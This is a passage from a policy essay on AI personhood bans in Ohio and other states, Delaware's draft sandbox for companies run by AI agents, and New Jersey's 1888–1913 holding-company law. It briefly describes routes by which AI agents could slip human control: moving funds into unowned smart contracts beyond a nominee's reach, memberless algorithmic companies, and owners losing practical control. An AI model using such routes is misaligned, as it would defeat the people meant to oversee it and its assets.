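A more relevant objection came from outside the hearings. The Consumer Choice Center's *Married to the Wrong Idea* criticises the bill's property clause. The group, which favours light regulation, argues that the bill's definition of AI is wide enough to include blockchain smart contracts, which may have no single owner once deployed. If Ohio declared that no AI system could own or control digital assets, the group warns, courts might treat any smart contract in the state as void.

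The same problem could affect decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), groups that use smart contracts to manage shared funds. It could also affect escrow programs that hold a buyer's money until a seller delivers.

Most of this defends business uses. People put money into escrow programs and DAOs to carry out human agreements, and they expect humans to get the money in the end. A narrower definition of AI would probably satisfy them. The group would prefer a "Right to Compute" law like Montana's. Ohio has a bill of that kind, House Bill 392, which Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a policy research organisation, supported before the same committee in February 2026. *R Street Testimony in Support of OH House Bill 392* (Thierer, 2026) describes the bill as a limit on further regulation of certain computational systems. It would protect people's freedom to use computers but would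 not give computers a right to property.

Still, the Consumer Choice Center's objection bears more directly on AI ownership than TechNet's does. Section 1357.05(B) would require a responsible human for every asset, and the Center sees that requirement as a threat to programs that work without one. If lawmakers exempted all smart contracts, an AI agent could move its funds into a contract that no human owned or could empty. The agent's former nominee would then have no practical way to take the money, even though the agent would have no legally enforceable right to it. A lobby could create a large gap in the limits this way without mentioning AI rights.

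### Little opposition in other states

For *Denying Personhood to AI* (2026), Austin Smith, Lucius Caviola and Heather Alexander compared the texts of all state bills denying AI personhood introduced since 2022 and looked for the motives behind them. Their summary, *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, reports that many of the bills share nearly identical wording and that there is ample evidence of coordination between states. It also reports "virtually no organized opposition" and little input from experts on AI or consciousness.

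They identify four motives for the bills: religious belief, fear that companies will blame their software for harm, concern for children who use chatbots, and hostility to the rights-of-nature movement. Claggett, for example, has cited the doctrine that only humans bear the image of God. People with such motives gain no money from the bans and would be hard to buy off with a share of AI agents' earnings.

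The Utah opponents Liebman describes were not an AI lobby either. Six residents spoke against the bill at its first hearing, including a campaigner who wanted legal personhood for the Great Salt Lake. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which brings cases on behalf of animals, later challenged the law in court. A trial judge dismissed the case in May 2025 without deciding whether the law was constitutional.

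Most of the published criticism of the AI provisions has come from academics and other researchers. Alexander and Simon (2025) call the Ohio bill overbroad in *Ohio's AI personhood ban risks outlawing the future*. Alexander and Caviola recommend waiting, partly because limited legal status might one day help courts punish AI agents by taking their assets. Liebman cites an article by Linda Halsey that urges Idaho to repeal its ban because the ban conflicts with the legal personhood of companies that AI systems operate. None of these writers appears to be a beneficiary of AI-controlled wealth.

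Opposition to these laws does not appear to have grown. In Idaho's House, 25% of voting members (17 of 67) opposed the 2022 law. The share was 16% (11 of 69) in Utah's House in 2024 and 2% in the Tennessee and Oklahoma houses in 2026. There was no such decline in the state senates, and the comparison is rough because the states have different politics and the earlier debates were mostly about nature and animals. But if agents' growing wealth had been producing a political constituency, the later bills should have been harder to pass.

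Idaho's agriculture industry, which supported the ban, was the only industry that played a visible part in passing any of these laws. Farmers gain nothing from the AI clause, so they are unlikely to defend it and would presumably accept its removal as long as cows remained property.

### Quiet politics and an anxious public

Lobbying can occur even when few witnesses testify on a bill. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied the rules on corporate takeovers in several European countries and Japan, and found that company managers usually got the rules they wanted when the public was not paying attention. Politicians gain few votes by mastering a technical subject, so they defer to managers' expertise, and managers can shape the rules in private meetings and expert committees. This advantage shrinks when voters start to care, because a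 politician can then win votes by defying business.

On this account, serious opposition to a ban might never appear at a hearing. There is no evidence that anyone spoke privately to Ohio's legislators against the ban after November 2025, but no public record would show it if someone had. Claggett's own plan to rewrite the definition is enough to explain at least some of the delay.

Culpepper's theory is less encouraging for anyone who wants to repeal a ban openly, because AI has become a prominent subject and the public is nervous about it. In an AP-NORC poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly. A Quinnipiac poll cited by *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) found that 86%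 wanted mandatory independent safety standards for AI developers, even if this slowed development.

Neither question was about property, and people may have no firm view on whether an AI agent should have a bank account. But a legislator who proposed repealing a ban on "AI personhood" would give their next election opponent an easy attack ad. Changing the definition of "AI system" or exempting smart contracts would attract much less attention. So would amending company law, as in Delaware's proposal for companies run by AI agents. Beneficiaries are more likely to get what they want through changes like these than through repeal.

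The Regulatory Review suggests that Oklahoma's bill should have expired after ten years unless legislators renewed it. This proposal was meant to keep the question of AI personhood open, but it could also help the beneficiaries of AI-controlled wealth. To end the law, they would only need to delay a vote on renewal, which is usually easier than getting the repeal of a permanent law through both houses and can be done much more quietly.

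### Too few and too new?

Defenders of the self-repeal argument can reply that the test came too early, since a lobby can't be expected to exist before the business it represents. They are clearly right about the first laws. When Idaho acted, there were no agent tokens and no chatbots with wealthy supporters. Truth Terminal got its first bitcoin four months after Utah's governor signed that state's law, and ClawBank announced Manfred's company about a week after the date that the law firm Orrick gives for Tennessee's law.

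The bans also have little immediate effect, as Alexander and Caviola point out, because AI systems already lacked legal rights. A sponsor in Tennessee can run an agent through a company as before, so even a rich and well-organised sponsor might reasonably decline to spend money fighting the law. But if the bans still restrict sponsors this little once sponsors are numerous and rich, the same reasoning would weaken the argument that they will lobby for AI economic rights.

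The reply is less convincing for TechNet, which has many established members and had already prepared testimony and sent someone to the hearing. Adding a paragraph on AI ownership would have taken almost no extra work. It might have been embarrassing, since a trade group would not want newspapers to report that it supports letting software own property. But TechNet was willing to be the only witness against a popular bill, and the objections that Ohio Capital Journal reports were about definitions and lawsuits. The simplest explanation is that its members already own their AI systems and are content with that.

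## Delaware's proposal for companies run by AI agents

Delaware may let AI agents run companies without giving them any right to the money those companies make. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated 2 June, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC, which an AI agent manages and a person or another company owns. This might satisfy the sponsors of AI agents enough that they never seek ownership rights for the agents.

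*Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reported that the bill was still a draft on 19 November 2026. Legislators expect to consider it in 2027. Because the bill imposes a tax, it needs votes from three-fifths of the members of each house, or 25 of 41 representatives and 13 of 21 senators.

### What the draft would allow

An AIC would work much like a limited liability company (LLC) with a single owner, called the member. The company could hold property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. The member would appoint an AI agent as manager to run the business without routine human supervision. An AIC could do anything lawful except banking.

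AICs would exist only inside a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which the state can waive some of its rules. The secretary of state would chair the committee that decides who gets in. She and the governor would also choose six of its ten voting members. Participants would have these main duties:

- The member must put in enough cash to keep the AIC "adequately capitalized". The secretary of state sets a minimum, and the AIC's assets must exceed its debts by more than that amount.
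- The agent must document every action it takes in a signed record, and the participant must keep the business's records for at least two years after the test.
- Before dealing with anyone, the AIC must disclose that it is a temporary test, that Delaware does not endorse it, that its owner has liability protection, and where to complain.
- The applicant must swear that it can shut the agent down, and must finish its test within 24 months.

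Two other limits follow from the draft's definition of "entity", which excludes individuals. Only a Delaware entity can apply, so a programmer with an agent would first have to form an ordinary company to own the AIC. An AIC may also test its business only with "counterparties", which must be entities too. Read literally, this means an AIC could sell to a restaurant but not to an individual. Quinn describes Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco where an AI agent called Luna makes decisions about stock and prices and hires the employees. The shop opened outside the sandbox, and on that reading it could not join if its customers were individuals.

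### The member keeps the money

The draft gives an AI agent the capacity to run a company but no entitlement to its profits or remaining assets. The member owns the profits, can withdraw money whenever enough capital remains, and can normally dissolve the company at will. The member also holds the residual claim, which is a right to whatever is left after an AIC has paid its debts.

The agent could not sue to protect the company's money either. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, wrote that an AIC could sue "at the agent's direction", but the draft lets only the member start a lawsuit in the company's name. The member owes the AIC duties of loyalty and care, but if he breached them by raiding its bank account, the AIC could sue him only if he started the lawsuit himself. Creditors have some remedies, but these protect their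 own interests.

A member who wanted his agent to have more could give up some of his own control. The draft seems to let an operating agreement, the company's internal rulebook, restrict payouts and remove the member's power to dissolve the company at will, but the agent could not enforce the agreement. A non-profit like the one Ayrey announced for Truth Terminal would probably protect an agent's funds better, since nobody owns a non-profit's surplus.

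### What sponsors would get that they don't have already

Sponsors can already run an agent through an ordinary LLC, as ClawBank's developer appears to have done with Manfred. An AIC would remove any doubt about the agent's authority to manage the company, which might reassure the businesses it deals with. The sandbox committee could also exempt participants from particular state laws, regulations and licences, provided the agency in charge of each rule agrees.

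The main attraction is a stronger liability shield. Any LLC protects its owner from the company's debts, but a court can sometimes make the owner pay if the company was merely his instrument. A company whose only manager is the owner's software looks vulnerable to that argument. Under the draft, if the AIC was adequately capitalised when the harm occurred, the owner would not be liable on the ground that it was his instrument or his agent. Ohio's bill does nearly the opposite, since a parent company that directly controls an AI while trying to shield itself could lose its protection.

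The shield has exceptions. A member is liable if he used the AIC for fraud or a willful violation of law, or if he let it do business that he knew or should have known was outside its stated purpose. The draft defines a violation as willful if the person "should have known" that the law prohibited that kind of conduct, which is broader than the usual meaning. The shield also doesn't cover the member's own misconduct, so a developer who carelessly built a dangerous agent could still face a claim for careless design.

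A sponsor with an AIC would have clear title, a recognised manager and limited liability, and would still keep all the profits. These benefits are worth having, but giving the agent a right to own property would add nothing to them.

An AIC may have only one member, so thousands of token holders could not own one directly. They could instead own the Delaware company that serves as its member. Their position would then be close to the "capacity alone" row of the worked example, with some cheap paperwork in place of the nominee's fee. That would be considerably better than owning GOAT. But a sponsor willing to give holders a real share of the profits can already do so through an ordinary company, and few have done so.

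### Who is behind the bill

The state has the most obvious interest in the proposal. According to the news site Spotlight Delaware, taxes and fees from the more than two million companies based in Delaware on paper bring in over $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue. Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez told a June meeting of the state's AI Commission that a new type of company would be "really a huge benefit to our state's revenues". Delaware is also trying to keep its existing business after attacks on its reputation from Elon Musk and others.

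The sandbox itself would earn Delaware very little. Each AIC would pay $1,000 a year, roughly what the state collects per company on average, so a hundred would bring in $100,000. Application fees are meant only to cover the committee's costs. Delaware would need 20,000 AICs to raise its company revenue by 1%, which could happen only if the form became permanent and popular.

Norm Ai, a startup that sells AI compliance software, leads the public-private partnership developing the framework for industry to use AICs. Its chief executive, John Nay, wrote the article with Patibanda-Sanchez. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that the public case for the proposal therefore came from the official who would run the programme and the founder of a company helping to build it. Companies that have to log everything an agent does and prove that it followed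 the rules are likely to buy compliance software, so Norm Ai stands to benefit from AI-run companies regardless of who keeps their profits.

John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer at the Wilmington firm Richards, Layton & Finger, was the proposal's principal drafter. Delaware lawyers have long drafted the state's company statutes, so his role is not unusual. But his profession would benefit from the proposal, because disputes over an AIC's sandbox transactions would have to go to the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, and local firms would presumably handle many of them.

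The draft would also benefit existing registered agents, the firms that receive legal papers on a company's behalf. Every AIC would need a registered agent with a staffed office in Delaware and more than 50 clients that are not AICs. This would keep out unreliable operators, but also any new firm that wants to specialise in AICs. The economist George Stigler argued that regulation often protects established firms from new competitors in this way.

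The billionaire investor Mark Cuban posted on X in April 2026 that an American state should let anyone form a company with an AI agent and a stablecoin. Governor Matt Meyer replied "On it!" and linked to Delaware's sandbox initiative. Cuban's post does not appear to have prompted the draft law, since the initiative already existed and the committee behind the draft had been studying the subject for about a year by June.

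### Did any company ask for it?

Spotlight Delaware found it unclear whether any large company or lobbying group had asked for the bill. There are some signs that nobody who wanted to run an AI agent was pressing very hard for it. When reporters asked which regulations applicants would want to escape, Patrick Callahan, the committee's chair, said "We'll find out when people apply", and another member, Allan Kyle, could not predict it either. If an industry had complained to Delaware about a regulation, it would presumably have named it.

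Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez ended their July article by inviting companies that build agents to help develop the framework, so they were still looking for participants a month after the draft appeared. Callahan has said that Morgan Stanley was already giving AI agents access to stock trading platforms, which shows that agents are active in finance but not that the bank wants an AIC.

In Delaware, the known push for the new legal form came from people who would sell it or related services, before its users had organised. Under the self-repeal argument, the demand would come from people who already make money from AI agents. Reform is therefore easier than the argument implies, because a state can create the form without waiting for those people to lobby. But the sellers would be satisfied with a company that humans own, and have no need to push for more.

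### A renewal vote after the companies exist

Under the draft, the sandbox would close 30 months after it starts, and the whole Act would expire 36 months after enactment unless the General Assembly extended it. The timetable below assumes the state takes the full six months allowed to get started.

| Months after enactment | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | Sandbox opens |
| 36 | Sandbox closes and the Act expires |
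| Up to 42 | Final report due, if a test runs until the sandbox closes |

With these dates, legislators might have to vote on an extension before the final report arrived, although Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez wrote that the trial would leave them "a full record for deciding how to legislate". An earlier start would not help much, because if a test ran to the end, the report would still be due after the Act expired. The committee may publish interim reports but does not have to. Drafters could easily fix the timing by requiring the final report six months before the Act expires.

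According to Spotlight Delaware, Patibanda-Sanchez wants the AIC to become part of the state's permanent law if the tests go well. By the time of the renewal vote, the state would have a programme to defend and the participants would have businesses that depended on it.

Suppose an AIC saves its owner $45,000 a year, the same as replacing the nominee in the worked example. At the same 10% discount rate, the saving would be worth about $78,000 over a two-year test, or $450,000 if the form became permanent. Twenty such owners would together have $9 million at stake in the renewal vote. The state would have a list of them, and they would be much easier to organise than 76,000 holders of GOAT.

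This is a small example of Pierson's policy feedback. A participant might have signed contracts that outlast the test, and the draft requires it to fulfil them or find someone else who will. It could then truthfully tell legislators that ending the test would disrupt its customers.

The public would have less information. Members' names would be public, but the draft exempts participants' applications and reports to the regulator from Delaware's freedom of information law. If an agent lost a customer's money and the parties settled quietly, voters might not hear about it before the vote unless the committee chose to publish something.

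The end date does give opponents one advantage, because the permission ends if Delaware's legislators do nothing. With an expiring ban, such as the one The Regulatory Review suggested for Oklahoma, inaction would end the restriction instead. Extending Delaware's law would probably need three-fifths of each house again, since it would keep the tax in force, so nine senators could stop it. The General Assembly also reserves the right to amend or repeal the law at any time, which should make it harder for the companies' members to claim that the state had promised them permanence.

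### The case for giving agents a company

Supporters point out that agents already do business. Callahan complains that nobody is clearly accountable when something goes wrong, and that the people who suffer are ordinary Delawareans and others who deal with the agents. Banning the activity would not help them, because an agent with a cryptocurrency key can spend money without anyone's permission.

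If such an agent ordered $50,000 of goods from a small supplier and never paid, the supplier today might have only a wallet address. If the agent had acted through an AIC, the supplier would know who owned the company, have a registration number to give to the regulator, and be able to sue in a court with clear authority over the case. The AIC would also have to keep cash on hand and a record of what its agent did.

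The draft would also make some of these lawsuits easier to win. Fraud claims, for example, usually depend on what the defendant knew and intended, which is hard to prove when the defendant's only manager is software. Unless the company proved otherwise, courts would presume that the agent knew any fact it had stored or could derive from its training, and that it intended the consequences a sensible person would have foreseen. An ordinary LLC that uses an AI agent doesn't face these presumptions.

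Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez add that if the United States offers no accountable home for AI-run businesses, they will move offshore and onto anonymous infrastructure that no court can reach. Regulators would then learn nothing about them until something went badly wrong. They say a limited trial would show which rules work while the sums are still small, and officials could suspend an AIC or shut it down. They also note that the modern corporation, the series LLC (which can separate its assets into compartments) and the public benefit corporation were all controversial before they became common.

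I think most of this is right about how an AIC benefits anyone who deals with one, but the problem is that using an AIC is voluntary.

Sponsors who do not want victims to find them will not apply, and agents that already operate through anonymous wallets will keep doing so. The likely applicants are respectable companies that would otherwise have used an LLC, such as Callahan's example, Morgan Stanley, which victims could already find.

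For those applicants, the fair comparison is with an ordinary company, and which of the two better protects victims depends on the size of the accident. Suppose the state sets the minimum capital at $500,000. If an AIC causes $300,000 of damage, it can pay in full, whereas an ordinary LLC might have no money. If it causes $20 million of damage, the $500,000 covers only a small part, and the stronger shield makes it harder to collect the rest from the owner.

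### Is the liability shield too strong or too weak?

Andrew Baker, a Berkeley law professor, told the Financial Times that the shield seemed too generous and that its backers had not sufficiently justified it, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). The $20 million accident shows why this objection is serious. A business that deals with an AIC gets a warning and can ask for better terms or walk away, but a pedestrian run over by the AIC's delivery robot has no such warning or choice.

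The law professor Ann Lipton, by contrast, questions whether an AIC would give its owner the intended protection, according to Jenkins (2026) in *Alternative Entities*. Jenkins asks why anyone would want to protect the owners of Skynet, the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films.

The draft's text gives at least one reason to doubt the protection. Members must add capital whenever an AIC needs it to stay adequately capitalised, and creditors can enforce that duty. An AIC that owes $20 million to accident victims is plainly short of capital, so the victims could argue that the member must make up the shortfall. The member would answer that another section frees him from the company's debts, including "by way of contribution". A court would have to decide which section takes precedence.

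Victims could also argue that $500,000 was never adequate. Besides the fixed minimum, the draft requires enough capital for the AIC's actual business, and a company that operates delivery robots plausibly needs more capital than one that edits spreadsheets.

Sponsors will want the legislature to settle these points in their favour before they put much money into an AIC. If it does, Baker's objection becomes stronger. If it instead requires members to top up the capital without limit, an AIC would protect its owner less than an ordinary LLC does, and few sponsors would apply.

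### Comer's inquiry

On 26 October 2026, James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Meyer about the proposal. TechSpot reports that Comer asked for documents on safety assessments and the industry's involvement, and warned that his investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter.

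The documents on industry involvement could show whether any company asked for the bill. But Comer may not be the one who receives them, because Democrats will control the House from January. *House Democrat warns 13 Trump allies to save their records* (Sprunt, 2026) identifies the committee's incoming chair as Robert Garcia of California. Garcia's letters in November were about investigating President Trump's associates, which suggests that Delaware company law is not his top priority. He may also be less inclined to investigate Meyer, a fellow Democrat.

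Garcia could still take up the matter, since Republicans aren't the only ones suspicious of AI companies. But a governor could outlast Comer's inquiry by waiting only about ten weeks from the date of the letter.

Comer's letter is still a warning to the bill's backers. The self-repeal argument depends on the public being too scattered to resist a change like this, but a senior congressman objected before anyone had introduced the bill. The proposal is an easy target because "Delaware wants AI to run companies" is simple to explain to voters, and adding that humans keep the profits does not make it sound any better.

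### Could an AIC lead to AI ownership?

In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre argue that granting the most advanced AI systems personhood, whether the kind humans have or the kind companies have, would be "both unjustified and disastrous". They see machine-run corporations as part of a slippery slope towards human disempowerment, and recommend registration, readable decisions and continued control by natural persons.

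Delaware's draft partly meets the last two recommendations. The state would register every AIC, and each agent would have to document its actions, although nothing guarantees that a human could understand the record. The draft is much weaker on control. A member can replace the agent or close the company, but the whole purpose of an AIC is to run a business without routine human supervision.

Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, expects a substantial push for AI personhood soon, from individuals, companies and the AI systems themselves. Companies have good reason to push for something like the AIC, but it is less clear why they would want the changes that would turn it into AI ownership.

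The legislature could make those changes with fairly short amendments that let the agent sue in the company's name, limit what the member may take out, or allow an AIC to continue without a member. Each could look like a technical correction and few voters would notice it, but members would notice immediately because it would weaken their control over the company's money. The twenty owners who lobbied to make the AIC permanent would be well placed to lobby against all three.

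The risk of losing control is greater if members stop paying attention. A large company might own hundreds of AICs and leave the agents to reinvest their earnings year after year. The company would still have the legal right to the money, but using it might mean dismantling businesses that no employee understood. In practice, the company would have lost control without anyone lobbying for that outcome.

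### Competition between states

The law professor Lynn LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) gives a different reason to expect looser rules. It discusses companies controlled by software, with no human in charge. An earlier article by Shawn Bayern had described how a person could create one by forming an LLC, writing an operating agreement that puts an algorithm in control, and then leaving, so that the company has no members. LoPucki thought such companies would do especially well in crime because there would be no human to arrest.

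LoPucki doubted that any one state could stop them. States compete for the fees that companies pay, and a company that dislikes one state's rules can move to another. A state that requires companies to disclose who controls them loses business to states that don't. New Jersey's earlier success in selling corporate charters shows that such competition can change the law quickly.

Delaware's draft blocks Bayern's method for AICs. An AIC must dissolve if it has no member, and no operating agreement can change that. It also cannot own another AIC. However, the member can be a Delaware company or trust, and the draft does not require a human at the top of the ownership chain. The only human it requires is a representative who acts for the member and need not own anything.

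The gap between a state's fees and its share of the harm would be especially wide in Delaware, which has about 0.3% of the US population. If the harm from AICs were spread evenly among Americans, Delaware's residents would suffer that share of it, while their government kept the whole $1,000 tax. The state would collect more than its residents lost unless the average AIC caused more than about $330,000 of harm a year.

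Delaware has more to lose than this suggests, because a scandal could damage a business worth $2 billion a year. That probably explains some of the draft's caution. A state with few companies to lose could be more reckless, and might allow AI-run companies without requiring minimum capital or awkward disclosures. Quinn notes that several states already recognise businesses governed by blockchain software, so Delaware would have competitors.

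Competition among states could give AI agents something close to an entitlement. Human members would not ask for a company without members, but a state could sell one to an agent that had money and no one to own the company. The agent could pay the fee from a wallet, and the state could see the opportunity without being lobbied.

The A-corp that Arbel and colleagues propose would rule this out, because identifiable humans would have to own it. They worry, for example, about several agents accidentally committing a crime together, when the user may barely know what happened and it may be unclear which developer's system did what. Delaware's AIC would protect owners more than the A-corp, since its member would generally not be liable if the company had enough capital.

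If LoPucki is right about competition, a state that adopted the stricter A-corp on its own would attract few companies. Congress could impose the same ownership rule on every state, which is roughly the interference that Comer threatened.

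## How New Jersey let corporations own other corporations

In 1888 New Jersey, which was competing with other states for company fees, began to let corporations own shares in other corporations. Most states did not allow this. By 1907 corporate taxes supplied more than half of New Jersey's revenue. This is the closest historical precedent for lifting a limit on what artificial persons can own. But New Jersey restored much of the limit in 1913, even though many people had profited from its removal.

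### Why one company could not own another

In the early nineteenth century, a state legislature usually created each corporation with a separate law that fixed its line of business. States later let people form companies by filing papers, but a company still had only the powers that state law gave it. An oil refiner, for example, could own land, barrels and cash, but it generally could not own shares in another refiner unless the legislature had given it special permission. If it bought them anyway, it acted beyond its powers (*ultra vires*), and the state could sue to cancel its charter.

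*Corporate Law Federalism in Historical Context*, a law review article comparing the United States with Canada, traces state limits on corporations to a long-standing American suspicion of concentrated power. Pennsylvania and Massachusetts, for example, capped an industrial company's capital stock at $1 million. A company that could buy its competitors' shares could get around such a cap and end competition. By 1890, 27 states had written antitrust provisions into their corporate or criminal statutes, and many of these provisions forbade companies to hold each other's stock.

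Judges also objected to one corporation controlling another because the law expected directors to run a company for its own stockholders and for the purpose the state had chartered it to serve. If a New York company controlled an Ohio company, the Ohio directors might do neither.

This was a much narrower disability than the one AI systems face. Corporations could already own most kinds of property, make contracts and sue.

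### The Standard Oil trust as a nominee device

By 1882 the owners of Standard Oil had interests in about forty companies in several states, and they wanted to run them as one business. They could not safely put all the shares in one corporation, so they had individuals hold the shares instead.

1. The shareholders of each company transferred their shares to nine trustees, who became the legal owners.
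2. The trustees gave them trust certificates in return, which the holders could sell.
3. The trustees voted the shares and chose each company's directors. They could choose themselves.
4. The companies paid their dividends to the trustees, who pooled the money and paid dividends on the certificates.
5. The certificate holders elected new trustees when the old ones left.

At the Standard Oil Company of Ohio, the trustees took 34,993 of the 35,000 shares. The company's directors kept the other seven.

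The trustees were nominees, and the certificate holders were roughly like token holders. But the certificate holders had a much better deal than the buyers of GOAT, because their certificates gave them a share of the profits and a vote in choosing the trustees.

The trustees also differed from the nominee in the worked example, who loses most of his income once the agent can hold its own assets, because they owned much of what they held in trust. When they wound up the trust in 1892, John D. Rockefeller held 256,854 of its 972,500 shares, or about 26%, so he gained about $264,000 for every $1 million that a safer legal form added to the value of the business. He could also expect to run whatever company replaced the trust. So although the trustees were the people best placed to defend the ban on corporate shareholding, they did not want to.

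### The courts attack the trusts

State attorneys general began suing the large combinations in the late 1880s. In 1889 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled against the Chicago Gas Trust Company, which had bought a majority of the shares in all four of the city's gas companies. A year later New York's highest court approved what it called "corporate death" for a sugar refiner that had joined the Sugar Trust.

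Ohio's attorney general, David Watson, sued Standard Oil of Ohio. The Observatory's *The Breaking Up of the Trust*, a chapter from the journalist Ida Tarbell's history of the company, reports that Marcus Hanna and others tried to talk him out of it. The company argued that it had never joined the trust, because its shareholders had signed the agreement as individuals and could do what they liked with their own shares.

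In *State v. Standard Oil Co* (1892), the Ohio Supreme Court rejected this argument. It called a corporation's separate personality a useful fiction that courts should ignore when people use it to defeat the law's purpose. All the shareholders had signed the trust agreement to put the company's business under the trustees' control, so the court treated their signatures as the company's own act. It also held that the certificate holders remained the "real owners" of the shares.

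The state had sued too late to cancel the company's charter, so the court instead barred the company from recognising the transfers to the trustees, paying them dividends or letting them vote. This was an effective way to attack a nominee, because the trustees' power depended on the company treating them as shareholders.

The certificates carried legal risk. In *McDonald v. Haggerty*, an Ohio case from 1893, an investor testified that his holding in the trust had been worth $35,000 before the judgment and was now worthless. He was probably exaggerating the damage to holders in general. Others had received shares in a New Jersey corporation, while he had pledged his trust shares as collateral and received none. Nobody gave evidence of what the new shares were worth.

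Rockefeller and his colleagues kept control of the business throughout. By 1899 they had moved it into a New Jersey holding company, a corporation that exists mainly to own shares in others. The holding company served the same purpose as the nine trustees had, but it was legal.

### How the law changed, 1888 to 1896

In 1888, before any of these three judgments, New Jersey passed its first general law allowing corporations to own each other's stock. An 1889 amendment let them freely buy the shares and assets of companies in other states. In 1896 a commission chaired by James B. Dill, a Wall Street lawyer, rewrote the whole corporation act. Under the new act a company could pursue almost any lawful business, last forever, merge with other companies and own their stock. The act did not prohibit trusts or monopolies.

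One permissive state was enough to weaken the limits everywhere. The Constitution's Commerce Clause restricted states' power to keep out companies chartered elsewhere, and courts applied the law of the state that chartered a company to its internal affairs. Investors could therefore combine factories in Ohio and Illinois under a New Jersey charter without persuading either state's legislature to change its laws.

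Between 1895 and 1904, half of all new American combinations were New Jersey corporations, and these accounted for nearly 80% of the total value, according to *Corporate Law Federalism in Historical Context*.

The original vote is harder to explain. In *Taxing Conditions*, a sociology dissertation on American corporate law, Jerneck (2015) examined how members of New Jersey's lower house voted in 1888 on two bills to ban cartels and three to allow corporate shareholding. The house passed all five. Democrats cast 73% of their possible votes for the cartel bans. They never voted against the shareholding bills, although they missed 53% of those votes. Both cartel bans then died in a Senate committee.

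Jerneck concludes that many legislators were thinking about cartels, the familiar method, and did not realise that a company could also limit competition by owning its competitors. Lawyers voted more consistently than other members, which fits this explanation. But 60 members is a small sample, and some of the absent Democrats may have understood the bills and preferred not to be on record.

If he is right, opponents of monopoly helped to legalise the holding company by accident.

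### What New Jersey earned

From 1883 New Jersey charged new companies a fee. Those with less than $100,000 of capital stock paid $25, and larger ones paid 20 cents per $1,000. At that rate a combination with $100 million of capital stock would pay $20,000. The state also taxed companies' capital every year, which mattered more in the long run. Governor Franklin Murphy pointed out in 1904 that a company paid the fee only once, while "the yearly tax remains".

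The figures below, from Jerneck, give the share of New Jersey's revenue that came from the two taxes together.

| Year | Share of state revenue | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1887 | 11% | Last year before the first shareholding law |
| 1889 | 18% | Amendment covering companies in other states |
| 1892 | 24% | Ohio's judgment against Standard Oil |
| 1896 | 32% | New corporation act |
| 1900 | 39% | Year after the peak of the merger wave |
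| 1904 | 48% | End of the merger wave |
| 1907 | 56% | Highest share |
| 1908 | 25% | Higher railroad taxes took effect |
| 1913 | 27% | Seven Sisters laws |

*Corporate Law Federalism in Historical Context* puts the highest share at more than 60%. Either way, a small state was paying for much of its government with money from companies that did most of their business elsewhere. Governors of both parties praised this income because it reduced the need to tax residents' property.

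### Who pressed for the change?

The usual explanation for why New Jersey let corporations own other corporations is that the state wanted revenue. *New Jersey Corporate Chartermongering, 1875–1929* (Grandy, 1989) describes a trade in which the state liberalised its corporation law in exchange for fees and taxes. "Chartermongering" is a pejorative term for this trade.

Jerneck disputes the claim that New Jersey changed its law because it was short of money. The state ran a deficit only three times between 1840 and 1915. New York had a stronger fiscal reason to act first, since it ran large deficits, had taxed companies' capital since 1880 and was home to many of the likely customers, but it turned the opportunity down. In one account he cites, Dill took his plan to New York's legislature before New Jersey's. The journalist Lincoln Steffens wrote that New York's party bosses rejected it because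 they would have lost their graft.

Jerneck's own explanation is that New York's leading politicians relied for campaign money on railroads, utilities and insurers, which had little interest in a new law for manufacturers. On this account, businesses already close to the politicians had more influence over the law than the manufacturers who would have gained from changing it. Olson's warning about outsiders applies here, and would apply equally to a startup that wanted its AI agents to own property when the established AI developers did not care.

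The business historian Alfred Chandler gave politics a smaller role. He argued that large corporations arose because they were more efficient, and that when they needed a law permitting holding companies, New Jersey's legislature "quickly obliged". This doesn't explain why New York didn't do the same. Later researchers also found that industries with heavy capital needs, where large size should have helped most, were no more likely to incorporate than others.

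Promoters, the financiers who arranged mergers and sold the resulting shares, wanted what New Jersey offered. The state let railroads merge from 1873, but manufacturers had no lawful way to combine through shareholding until 1888. During the recession of 1883 to 1885, falling demand gave every industry a reason to limit competition. Railroads merged then, but other companies did not start until 1889, soon after the law changed. The old limit had therefore cost people money, as the third premise of the self-repeal argument requires.

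Dill is the best-documented advocate. *Corporate Law Federalism in Historical Context* attributes the reforms of the late 1880s to his lobbying, although Jerneck explains the 1888 vote without him. Dill had a professional interest in the result, because every out-of-state client needed somebody who understood New Jersey company law. The Online Books Page's *More about James B. Dill* lists several editions of his guides to it. As with Delaware's proposal for companies run by AI agents, the most visible support came from people who would sell services to users of the law.

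Holders of trust certificates play no part in the lobbying in any of these accounts. The large holders were the promoters and trustees, and the small holders could wait to receive their new shares.

The state's interest in revenue probably did more to preserve the law than to create it. By Jerneck's count, all five attempts to change New Jersey's corporate law against the interests of established companies failed when the existing law supplied the state's largest source of revenue, while eight of fifteen succeeded at other times. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the eight successes were parts of a single package in 1913.

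### The Seven Sisters

Seven bills to restrict the 1896 act failed between 1897 and 1910. In January 1913 Governor Woodrow Wilson, who had just won the presidency, used his last annual message to ask the legislature for stricter laws, saying that the state's corporation law amounted to "an explicit license of holding companies". New Jersey's reputation as the "mother of trusts" had embarrassed him during the campaign, and Theodore Roosevelt had taunted him for doing nothing about it as governor.

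The Democratic legislature passed seven laws, soon known as the Seven Sisters. They prohibited agreements in restraint of trade, some kinds of price discrimination, and the purchase or holding of a competitor's shares. The ban on shareholding restored the part of the old limit on corporate ownership that mattered most to the combinations.

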